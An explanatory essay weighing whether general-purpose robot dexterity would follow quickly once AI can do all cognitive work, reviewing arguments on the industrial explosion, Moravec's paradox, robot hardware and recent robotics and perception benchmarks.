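# Would general-purpose robot dexterity follow quickly once AI cognition is solved?

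## What the claim says and what its terms mean

The industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in physical production that would begin once robots could build the factories that make more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the organisation Forethought, describes it as a feedback loop in which robot factories keep producing more and better robot factories. The note tentatively estimates that the number of robots in the world could at first double in about a year; the most recent doubling took six years.

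The loop needs machines that can do physical work, because people are the one input that a factory cannot make. A company that doubles its machines today also has to double its staff. Using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. But that figure depends on robots being able to do everything the workers did. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, from the same series, sorts the tasks that such an economy would need. More than half are tasks that a remote worker could do or that would no longer be necessary. Another 6% consist of operating machines such as cranes, and 8% of inspecting things and reading instruments. The last third need a body that moves about and something like hands, so an AI with no body could do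 much of the paperwork but could not keep the industrial explosion going.

So the forecast rests on a further claim, that general-purpose robot dexterity will follow quickly if AI cognition is solved. This is hard to test because the condition has not been met. By Binder's own account, current systems are not close to doing all human mental work, so a robot that drops plates in 2026 does not refute the claim. Skill at folding shirts does not prove it either, because that skill may come from many recordings of shirt-folding and owe little to general intelligence. The terms "cognition solved", "dexterity" and "quickly" are also loose enough that two people could agree on every fact about robots and still disagree about the claim.

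### Three readings of "cognition solved"

Roughly, cognition is solved when AI can do all the mental work people do, at a competitive cost. Many writers call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but definitions of AGI differ. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used the same evidence to test the claim that existing AI systems already amount to AGI under several families of definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Forecasts also vary with wording. The paper cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two descriptions sound nearly the same.

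On the most modest reading, "AI cognition is solved" means that AI can do all desk work, that is, any job that consists of reading, thinking, talking and using a computer. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a precise test close to this reading, although it measures basic mental abilities instead of jobs. The test scores an AI on ten abilities of a well-educated adult, each worth 10%. It leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure the mind and not its actuators or sensors. The closest it comes to hand movement is the speed and accuracy of moving a mouse pointer, so an AI could score 100% without ever being connected to a robot.

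A more demanding reading also requires the AI to learn new skills from as little practice as a person needs. This reading goes back to François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which separated intelligence from skill. By Chollet's definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks neither knew in advance, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up with more skill. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark in the same tradition, counts the moves a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen and compares that count with people's.

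The most ambitious reading is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in virtually every field. This is roughly the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in a long list of competing definitions.

How much a forecaster still has to prove depends heavily on which of these they mean. Suppose AI learns as efficiently as people do, including learning to move. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, a person operating an unfamiliar machine becomes passable within hours and proficient within months. An AI that learned at the human rate would do the same with a robot, and its owner could then copy the skill to every robot of the same build. This premise nearly implies that dexterity would follow quickly, leaving only doubts about the robot's body, such as whether its hand is strong enough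 or can feel enough. But the premise is also much harder to meet, and AI's skill at writing software doesn't establish it.

The word "almost" matters because Chollet's definition measures learning over a particular range of tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* environments are puzzles on a screen, so an AI could match people on them and still need an enormous amount of practice to tie a knot. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, gives some reason to think an AI can have one of these abilities without the other. It counts both motor control and learning by practice as cognitive abilities, and notes that in humans learning a skill by practice is separable from learning facts.

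On the desk-work reading, by contrast, the claim is an open empirical question. An AI might design gearboxes and draft contracts and be hopeless at steering a hand, or the same training might give it both. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* objects that this separation is artificial. People already drive vehicles, fly drones and perform surgery from a distance, so an AI that can do all remote work must be able to operate machines as well. That is a fair point about the word "remote", but it proves less than it seems to. If remote work includes steering a robot's hands, then robot control is part of what "cognition solved" means, and the claim becomes true by definition, at least as far as control goes. To leave something to find out, desk work has to exclude jobs that consist of steering a machine. (Binder also argues that desk work and machine control draw on the same underlying skills,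 which is a claim about the world and needs evidence.)

Other definitions of AGI include physical ability. One test listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* requires a machine to enter an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. *Physical AI* (2026) proposes the term "physical AGI" for systems that act effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, and learn more when they don't know enough. If AGI is defined this way, its arrival cannot be a reason to expect capable robots, because they would have to exist first. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes the inclusion of physical tasks as one of the main differences between definitions of AGI, and argues that excluding them is itself a judgement about which work is valuable.

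A superintelligent AI could presumably invent better hands and better training methods, so how quickly dexterity followed would depend on how long the building and testing took. Binder explicitly assumes no superintelligence. Davidson and Hadshar, however, expect the industrial explosion to start after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. The AI in their scenario may therefore be well past human level before robots take over much physical work.

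### Dexterity, as distinct from precision, strength and speed

In robotics, manipulation means changing the position or state of objects by touching them. Dexterity is the more demanding ability to handle varied, unfamiliar objects and tools reliably and at useful speed. Industrial machines have long been precise, strong and fast without being dexterous.

A robot arm that welds car bodies can bring the torch to the same seam all day more accurately than any human welder. This is partly because, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) explains, engineers design the workplace together with the robot so that nothing unexpected happens. If a screw drops and rolls under a bracket, the arm carries on welding. To put the screw back, even an arm with a camera and a gripper would have to find it among the shadows, grip whichever end sticks out, turn it round and start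 it in its hole without crossing the thread. An apprentice does this in seconds with a weaker and much less accurate arm. Starting the screw in its hole is a contact-rich task, which means that success depends on managing forces during touch.

Researchers have not settled on a single definition of dexterity. *Survey of Learning-based Approaches for Robotic In-Hand Manipulation* (2024) follows the convention of calling a hand dexterous if it has many independent movements and can shift an object within its own grasp. *Dexterous Manipulation through Imitation Learning* (2025) focuses more on the task, describing dexterous work as going beyond picking things up and putting them down to include using tools, reorienting objects and complex assembly. In *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that dexterity should be measured by performance,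 because counting joints shows only what a hand might do. Measuring performance is the better approach for the industrial question, since a factory owner cares whether the robot can drive a screw, however many joints it uses.

Their own score shows how much still depends on the weighting. It combines correctness, from 0 to 1, with speed relative to a human average:

Score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

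A hand that completes a task perfectly but takes four times as long as a person has a speed of 0.25 and scores 0.85, though on a production line it would do only a quarter of a person's work per hour. The scoring is still reasonable for comparing research hands, which often fail outright. The benchmark also uses a fixed set of objects, many of them on rails or rods, and the published results come from hands under human control. It therefore measures what a hand can do with known objects when a competent mind controls it, whereas general-purpose dexterity also requires handling unfamiliar objects.

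### What "quickly" could mean

"Quickly" refers to the time between solving AI cognition and somebody having machines with general dexterity that work reliably at a tolerable cost. This excludes the time needed to build enough of them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* distinguishes the delay caused by having too few robots, which affects any forecast, from the extra delay caused by not knowing what to build or how to build it. Only the extra delay bears on the claim.

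If general-purpose robot dexterity follows within months of solving AI cognition, the delay adds almost nothing to the forecast. Binder expects total production to take several years to double anyway, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and is short of the machine tools needed to make more.

A delay of a few years would partly overlap with that same build-out. Companies could build power stations and chip factories while engineers were still improving the hands, and human workers directed by AI could do the jobs that were hardest for robots. The forecast would be pushed back but otherwise stay much the same. The delay could still matter a good deal to governments. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production.

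A lag of more than a decade would be a different forecast, because ten missed annual doublings come to a factor of about a thousand. Physical output would probably still boom, since Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI direction of human labour could raise it about tenfold. But they treat this as a one-time gain, after which the number of available people limits growth. Binder's arithmetic gives a similar limit. If humans must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, but if they must do the whole hands-on third, it can grow only about threefold, before counting anyone who moves in from other sectors.

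### How a robot works and how it learns

A robot works in a loop. Sensors, such as cameras and gauges in the joints, detect the surroundings and the robot's own position. A program called the policy turns those readings into movement commands. Actuators, the motors and gearing or other devices that move the joints, carry out the commands, and the sensors then register the result. The end effector is the device at the end of the arm, such as a gripper, a suction cup, a welding torch or a hand with fingers. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a joint or mechanism can move. A door hinge has one, and an arm needs at least six to bring a tool to any position and any angle within its reach.

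Parts of the loop run at very different speeds. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a small drone whose map of its surroundings may update twice a second and its route ten times a second, while its flight controller makes about 200 corrections a second. Good judgement in the slower parts does not by itself produce quick, accurate corrections.

Solving cognition would bear most directly on the policy. It would leave the existing sensors, actuators and end effectors exactly as they were, until someone designed and built better ones. Most current research trains the policy as a neural network instead of writing it by hand, and some of these networks, known as vision-language-action models, start from a model that has already learned from images and text. The basic methods are these:

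- Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. The training program compares the policy's movements with the expert's and, as Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains, uses the discrepancy as the signal for improvement.
- Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error against a score. Nobody shows the robot what to do, so it may need a great many attempts, and when the score arrives only at the end it is hard to tell which movement earned it.
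- Teleoperation is direct control of a robot by a person at a distance, either to get work done or to record demonstrations for imitation learning. The recordings can contain only what the operator manages to make the robot do, and Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, point out that this excludes some motions that are trivial for the machine, such as turning a wrist joint through several full revolutions.

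## The argument from strong AI to capable robots

The argument that dexterous robots would quickly follow strong AI has four premises. Binder makes the strongest case for it, and although he doesn't number the premises, his article contains all of them:

1. A mind able to do every remote job has the skills needed to control a body.
2. Existing machines can do skilled work under competent control.
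3. Abundant AI labour can soon supply whatever data or hardware is still missing.
4. Companies can redesign production so that it needs less dexterity.

The argument can survive if some of these premises partly fail. If premises 1 and 2 were completely true, an AI could take over today's machines and start work, and the other premises would be unnecessary. Premise 3 covers the shortfalls. If the AI turned out to be clumsy or the robot's fingers too weak, AI researchers would have to collect the data or design better fingers, and how quickly dexterity followed would depend mostly on how long that took. Premise 4 lowers the level of dexterity required. A factory in which no machine has to retrieve a screw from under a bracket would contribute to the industrial explosion, but its robots would be no more dexterous than before.

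### Premise 1: from remote work to controlling a body

Binder argues that to replace every remote worker, including mechanical engineers and animators, an AI must be good at real-time control, spatial reasoning, predicting how objects will move, and learning on the job. He concludes that a system with those skills "can also operate a robot". He sees early signs of this in current language models, which already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, mostly by supplying the high-level decisions.

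Real-time control is the doubtful item on that list. An animator can spend an hour adjusting how a hand closes round a cup, but a robot has to correct its grip while the cup is slipping. *Robot-Use Agents*, an MIT researcher's essay on language models that drive robots, lists the long delay between commands as a remaining limitation and rates such robots far below ones with dedicated control programs. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder accepts that today's large models are too slow for quick corrections, but argues that future models may run much faster and that a separate fast network can handle the corrections in the meantime. Most grasps and fine adjustments last only a second or two, so a fleet of arms or a simulator could practise them in vast numbers. That may well work, but it relies on the large-scale practice described in premise 3 rather than on skills the AI picked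 up from remote work.

Tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have and can't easily write down, raises a similar problem. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could keep itself going without any people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects that developers will train AI on such know-how because it is profitable, or that AI will work it out by reading and experimenting. Binder adds that desk jobs also depend on tacit knowledge, so an AI that does them all must be able to acquire it. This is a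 good reply about learning in general, but it is less convincing about learning by touch, because desk jobs don't teach skills such as feeling when a bolt is tight enough.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also defends premise 1. His definition of AGI in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (Byrnes, 2025) includes the skilful use of teleoperated robots "after only a few hours of practice". When a commenter suggested that people might keep the job of preparing new places for robots, Byrnes replied that robots could string the network cables themselves, and that humans never needed intelligent extraterrestrials to prepare new environments for them.

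A definition can't by itself show that such an AI is coming. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes also has a particular kind of AI in mind, a future "brain-like" system that would do what human brains do. He predicts that language models will always remain weaker than the brain in some respects, and thinks they struggle more the further a task is from their training data. (Binder's examples of recent progress include original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, which are evidence against a general inability to handle novelty, though proving theorems is very different from grasping objects.) So Byrnes supports premise 1 for an AI that learns as efficiently as a person, which might exclude one that had mastered desk work through enormous amounts of training.

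A fair test of premise 1 would have an AI that can do all desk work and a human beginner each practise for the same few hours on a robot that people already operate well. If the beginner became passable and the AI was still very bad at it, the premise would be false. Even this test slightly favours the beginner, who has had a lifetime of handling objects. No such AI exists yet, so the available evidence is indirect. If language models kept getting better at desk work for years while their control of the same robot arm barely improved, that would count against the premise.

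### Premise 2: what existing machines can do

"Hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation," Binder writes. He blames the narrow use of industrial arms on control: the arms could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great cost. When people controlled machines remotely, as with the manipulators that have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, the machines did skilled work. He attributes the shortage of good general-purpose bodies to the lack of a controller clever enough to run them, which gave companies little reason to build them. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the premise that existing machines are adequate, because it implies that good general-purpose bodies still have to be built.

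Recent household robots give the premise some support. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of challenges including buttoning and hanging up a shirt and opening a door with a key. Scientific American reports that he expected robots to need years, but that they began meeting the challenges within months. According to *Part 5*, the company Physical Intelligence completed most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, although no one has yet completed a harder set that Holson posted later. The result suggests that poor control had been limiting what even quite crude hardware could do. It is much less relevant to premise 1, because developers usually train such robots on recordings of people guiding them through the task.

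Cotra also leans towards thinking that humanoid robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Lee disagrees, partly because of the robots' hands and partly because their bodies wear out. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for only an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, which a demonstration video wouldn't show. Lee gives the company Starship as a cautionary example. Its delivery robots are simple boxes on wheels that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. Six years ago they worked well enough that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still haven't spread that widely.

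Binder's own cost estimate shows why durability matters. If a $30,000 robot works round the clock in place of one worker paid $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At a quarter of the worker's speed, it would still pay for itself in under six months. But if a motor in its elbow wears out every week, as in Lee's example, the robot may never pay for itself.

If a person can steer a robot through a task remotely, the robot's body must be capable of that task, whatever is wrong with its software. Failure is less informative because the fault may lie in the body or in the clumsy controls, so Binder treats these performances as a lower bound on what the machine can do. Premise 2 would be seriously weakened if practised operators with good controls and plenty of time still couldn't do ordinary factory work, or if they could but the machines kept breaking down. The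 recordings Binder relies on don't fully rule this out, since by his account they contain few examples of robots using tools or doing forceful work.

### Premise 3: AI labour and the missing pieces

If some data and hardware are still missing when AI masters all desk work, Binder expects AI to help close the gap. Companies would build a range of robots with plausible strength and dexterity, put them to work and see where they failed. The AIs operating them could report exactly what was going wrong and design better ones. He thinks this would require engineering but no new science, and expects it to happen during the several years companies would need anyway to manufacture enough robots.

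Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes the main objection. Developers can test an improved AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but they have to test a new robot algorithm on robots, which is expensive. Hardware is even harder to test. A simulation might help developers decide where to put the touch sensors in an artificial skin but poorly predict how the skin holds up after a month of intense use. AI researchers could test a hundred materials side by side, but however intelligent they were, they would still have to wait a month for the results before designing the next round.

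In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that abundant AI labour would speed up research most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and less in fields that need slow or costly experiments, such as drug development. Robotics involves both kinds of work, so premise 3 depends on how much of the experimental work engineers can move into simulation.

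A reader of the Inference Magazine article replied that AIs wouldn't need to do robotics research. People learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could do the same. If that is right, premise 3 hardly matters. But the reply assumes premises 1 and 2, while the objection concerns a world in which one of them does not fully hold.

If AI took over most of the thinking in robotics laboratories but robots improved no faster, because everyone was waiting for prototypes and wear tests, that would count against premise 3. A simulator good enough to replace most of those tests would count strongly in its favour.

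### Premise 4: production that needs less dexterity

Binder argues that factories require dexterity today because engineers designed every process around workers with hands. A robot doesn't need to grip a drill if engineers mount the drill on its arm, just as AI programming agents don't need to type at keyboards. Even human work often needs less than a whole hand, as amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses show.

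Lee accepts much of this point, though he doubts much of the rest of the argument. He thinks large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after the world's machines were redesigned with bigger knobs.

A large amount of work that stayed delicate after a serious attempt at redesign would be evidence against premise 4. Binder expects some work like this, especially routing floppy wires and work that people do by feel where they can't see. He guesses that a few percent of tasks couldn't be automated if automation had to be complete today. For construction, he acknowledges that the rigorous method would be to grade every task, which he hasn't done. The exact share matters because production can grow about 33-fold before it needs more workers if 3% of the work still needs people, but only fivefold if 20% does.

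### Why Davidson and Hadshar expect a delay

Davidson and Hadshar expect the same destination as Binder, and a similar pace of growth at first. (The agreement on pace is not entirely independent, since they thank Binder, among others, for suggesting one of the two methods behind their estimate.) But they think AI will automate physical tasks after cognitive ones, and they give three reasons:

- Cognitive tasks are less wide-ranging, especially in key fields such as AI research.
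- Much more data exists on how people do them, such as documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather.
- Cognitive tasks are entirely virtual, so they avoid the frictions of the real world.

These are good reasons to expect robots to come second, but weaker reasons to expect a long wait once AI has solved cognition. AI research may be a narrow field, but an AI that can do every desk job has mastered a very wide range of tasks. The shortage of data matters only if the AI still needs far more examples than a person does, which would not be true of an AI that could learn to operate a new machine in hours. Real-world friction remains just as strong a reason, because parts break and factories take time to build however clever the AI is. Davidson and Hadshar also guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four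 years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

They are confident that robots can eventually match our physical abilities because the human body shows that such abilities are possible. Evolution is a blind search, they argue, so it would be surprising if it had reached the physical limits, and some animals and specialised robots already outdo people in particular respects. This is persuasive about what engineers could eventually build, but it doesn't show how long they would take. Lee points out that aeroplanes are in some respects far more sophisticated than birds, yet nobody is close to building a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. A hand that works for hours and heals when cut might likewise need a different kind of technology, which could take decades to develop.

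Neither side estimates how long dexterous robots would take to arrive after cognition is solved. Binder expects most of the remaining engineering to happen during the build-out, while Davidson and Hadshar place a stage of human labour before fully autonomous factories. Binder remarks that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years spent adopting it would be negligible by comparison. That is reasonable for dating the industrial explosion, but it doesn't help with the claim about dexterity, because the dispute there is about those few years.

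### People directed by AI

In the interim stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI guides people who still do the physical work. Workers wear cameras and microphones, which could be ordinary phones, and an AI watches them and advises each one in real time. It also uses the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and coordinates large numbers of people on complicated projects. This requires only cognitive advances, so it could begin before dexterous robots exist, if workers and regulators accept it.

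Their estimate that output would rise about tenfold multiplies three rough factors. Better-guided workers would produce about twice as much, better-run organisations would add a factor of about three, and people leaving desk jobs for manual ones would double the manual workforce. The factor for individual workers rests on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Some of that gap probably comes from knowing what to do next, which an earpiece can supply, but some must come from practised manual skill, which the former office workers would lack.

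This stage could also help with premise 3, because thousands of workers wearing cameras would produce a huge amount of egocentric (first-person) video that robots might learn from.

Even Lee thinks a society in which AI directs people through cameras and earpieces would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. Cotra suggests that such a society might need only a few thousand workers alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs robots can't do are scattered across the world. If a robot in a Chilean mine can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

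## Moravec's paradox and whether it predicts anything

Moravec's paradox is the oldest reason to doubt premise 1. It is the observation that computers do well at many things people find hard, such as playing chess, and badly at things people find easy, such as picking up the chess pieces. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard, and perhaps impossible, to get them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old. If that is a general rule, an AI could do all desk work and still be very bad at operating a robot.

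Moravec was describing a result that had surprised his whole field. He recalls in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only had to reason performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By his 1991 estimate, an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving.

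He explained this by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain are very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, it seems difficult only because people are bad at it.

Moravec's timeline was badly wrong. He expected robots to be able to manipulate most objects between 2000 and 2010, once they had computers capable of a billion calculations per second. Computers reached that speed on time, but robots still couldn't manipulate most objects. He also expected robots to combine their physical skills with human-like reasoning only in the 2030s, so the paradox's originator thought robots would handle objects before they could reason like humans.

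### Erdil's version

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2024) tries to repair the evolutionary explanation. He points out that how long ago a skill evolved can't alone determine how hard it is for AI, because basic communication is also very old, and computers exchange information far faster than people do.

Erdil's argument starts with the size of the human genome, which he puts at about 400 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Storing the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes, roughly 250,000 times more. (Two bits for each of the genome's 3 billion base pairs would give 750 megabytes, but the difference is far too small to affect the argument.) So evolution can't have encoded the strength of every connection in our genes. It could only shape the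 brain's general layout, its learning procedure and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

Erdil then estimates how much computation that learning takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

The leading AI systems already train on at least as much computation as this and on far more data. If their learning algorithms were as good as the brain's, they should be superhuman, so the brain must still have better algorithms for some tasks. Erdil expects these to be old tasks that mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it helps little when nobody around you is. Reasoning is useful, but too recent for evolution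 to have improved it much.

He also suggests recognising a heavily optimised skill by how little people differ at it. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. People judge difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the average, so they consider chess hard and walking easy. Erdil predicts that AI will tend to automate a task sooner if the gap between typical and excellent performers is large, given equal training. He expects it to automate research, software and digital art before car repair, plumbing and surgery.

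A commenter on a crosspost of Erdil's article objected that gymnasts and basketball players differ enormously from everyone else. Another replied that those sports aren't ancient skills. Walking a marathon takes about nine hours, four and a half times the record, but giving an ordinary chess player four and a half times as long to think wouldn't help them beat a champion.

The reply works for walking but runs into a problem with factory work. Screwdrivers were invented after algebra, so evolution can't have selected anyone for using them. It may have selected for the grip, eyesight and sense of force that using one requires, but then somebody has to judge how much each job depends on those older abilities, which is difficult in cases like surgery. Surgery is a recent skill and surgeons presumably vary a lot in ability, which by Erdil's marker should make it easier to automate, yet he puts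 it among the jobs that will resist automation. He does call his picture speculative and the marker one signal among many.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, used language models to score about 19,000 job tasks for exposure to automation, based on Erdil's criteria. Management, technical and scientific jobs scored highest, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs scored lowest. The index is a useful statement of the prediction but not much of a test, because the scores depend on Erdil's criteria.

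### Is the pattern real?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, he says that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is, and researchers have no reason to discuss them. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. If you ignore both groups, the only tasks left are easy for one and hard for the other, so difficulty appears to be reversed. An earlier essay, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, reached a similar conclusion, that difficulty for people and difficulty for computers are only loosely related, not opposites.

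Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. When Moravec called reasoning easy, he had in mind 1970s programs like STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs failed outside small worlds with fixed rules, because reasoning about the real world takes common sense. Narayanan suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without the older abilities it depends on. This would support premise 1, since an AI that could do every desk job would have had to acquire many of those abilities already.

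Recent results in mathematics fit Narayanan's argument less well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis among AI's recent achievements, yet the same models still miscount coffee mugs. Narayanan also suggests that AI improves fastest where it can get quick and accurate feedback, as in chess, and this fits better. A computer can check a proof automatically. A camera can often check whether a screw is in its hole too, but each attempt to insert the screw takes real time and might strip the thread.

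Narayanan's best evidence is the history of computer vision. People used to cite seeing as a standard example of the paradox, until AI suddenly became much better at recognising objects around 2012 and 2013. Most of the scientific ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but suitable chips weren't available until later. Narayanan concludes that robotics could have a similar breakthrough at any time, and that people who rely on the paradox to assume otherwise are falsely reassured.

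That is a good argument against predicting a long delay, but the breakthrough in vision didn't solve all of robot perception. Newman (2026) writes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that picking out an object in a crowded scene and working out where to grasp it is still an unsolved problem. A machine can recognise a mug in a photograph long before it can safely take one from a full cupboard.

### The Robot Olympics

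In *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020), the roboticist Eric Jang describes filming himself opening a packet of dates. He counted about 14 skills in 36 seconds, including adjusting his grip when it slipped. Teams at Google had taken two to three years to build a system for one of these skills, picking up almost any object. If the other 13 took as long, he wrote, robots were "a long, long way" from human ability. Developing those 13 skills one after another at that rate would take 26 to 39 years.

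Benjie Holson's challenge tested that kind of pessimism, although he meant it to push robots only slightly beyond their existing abilities. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he wrote that robots trained on demonstrations had no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch and a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. He then chose 15 household tasks, in five events, that seemed to require more than this. A robot could take ten times as long as he did, but it had to work by itself. He guessed that robots were three to ten years away from hanging up a dress shirt.

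About three months later Physical Intelligence published its attempt, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company took a general model that it had already trained on many robot tasks and fine-tuned it, meaning that it trained the model further on recordings of each new task. Most tasks needed under nine hours of recordings. The results by event were:

| Event | Hardest task completed | What happened with the top task |
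|---|---|---|
| Doors | Going through a self-closing door with a lever handle (gold) | Completed |
| Laundry | Turning a sock inside out (silver) | The gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve |
| Tools | Using a key (gold) | Completed, after picking the key up from a table |
| Fingertips | Using a dog-waste bag (silver) | The robot could peel an orange only with a tool, against the rules |
| Wet work | Washing a greasy pan (gold) | Completed |

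On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. A robot that could wash a pan might therefore still fail nearly half the time, which is good enough to win a medal but too unreliable to be useful in a kitchen. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or another sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, he still lists as unclaimed a stricter version of the key task, in which the robot has to sort out the keys within one hand.

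Even so, the result is bad news for anyone using the paradox to forecast decades of failure. Holson says most of the tasks fell about a year and three months sooner than he expected, and he has cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. Jang's sum went wrong because robots no longer have to acquire each skill through its own multi-year project. (The nine hours leave out all the work that went into the general model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

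Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but had no earlier robot training. This comparison is the most relevant result for premise 1. The model never completed a task and on average got only 9% of the way through. Its general knowledge of objects such as keys evidently didn't help it much in handling them. This is weak evidence against the idea that robot control follows automatically from general knowledge, because the model was far from able to do all desk work and nobody has run the same comparison with an AI that can.

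### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* tests perception without a robot. Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average fell to about 86%.

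Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistake, behind 31% of them, was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, which is a worrying weakness for a robot that has to reach for objects. Letting the models reason for longer did little to help, because reasoning can't recover a detail the model failed to see. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions when it moved from low to high reasoning effort, but only 3.1 points on vision.

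People and models also did badly on different types of question. People scored lowest on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but was among the models' weakest areas. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship.

This looks like the test Narayanan wanted, but the selection of questions has exactly the flaw he described. The researchers kept a question only if it had tripped up at least one model, and the final exam also left out questions that too many people got wrong. Less selective tests show a much weaker pattern:

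- *HumanVQA* (2026) includes 518 questions about images that at least 85% of people answer correctly. All eleven strong models solved 261 of them, and only two questions defeated nine or more models.
- *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people and models on mazes, sudoku and other puzzles. Within each type, the puzzles that people found harder were usually harder for the models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72.
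- *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, found that difficulty for agents broadly followed difficulty for people. The exception was that 44% of the tasks people found easy were still hard for agents, because of the demands on perception and interaction.

So Narayanan seems to be right that there is no general reversal. The remaining weakness is narrower, in seeing and interacting, and it may not last. On the exam's strictest measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% on vision and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2% on vision, not far below its 98.3% on mathematical and rule-following questions.

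### An order of difficulty without a timetable

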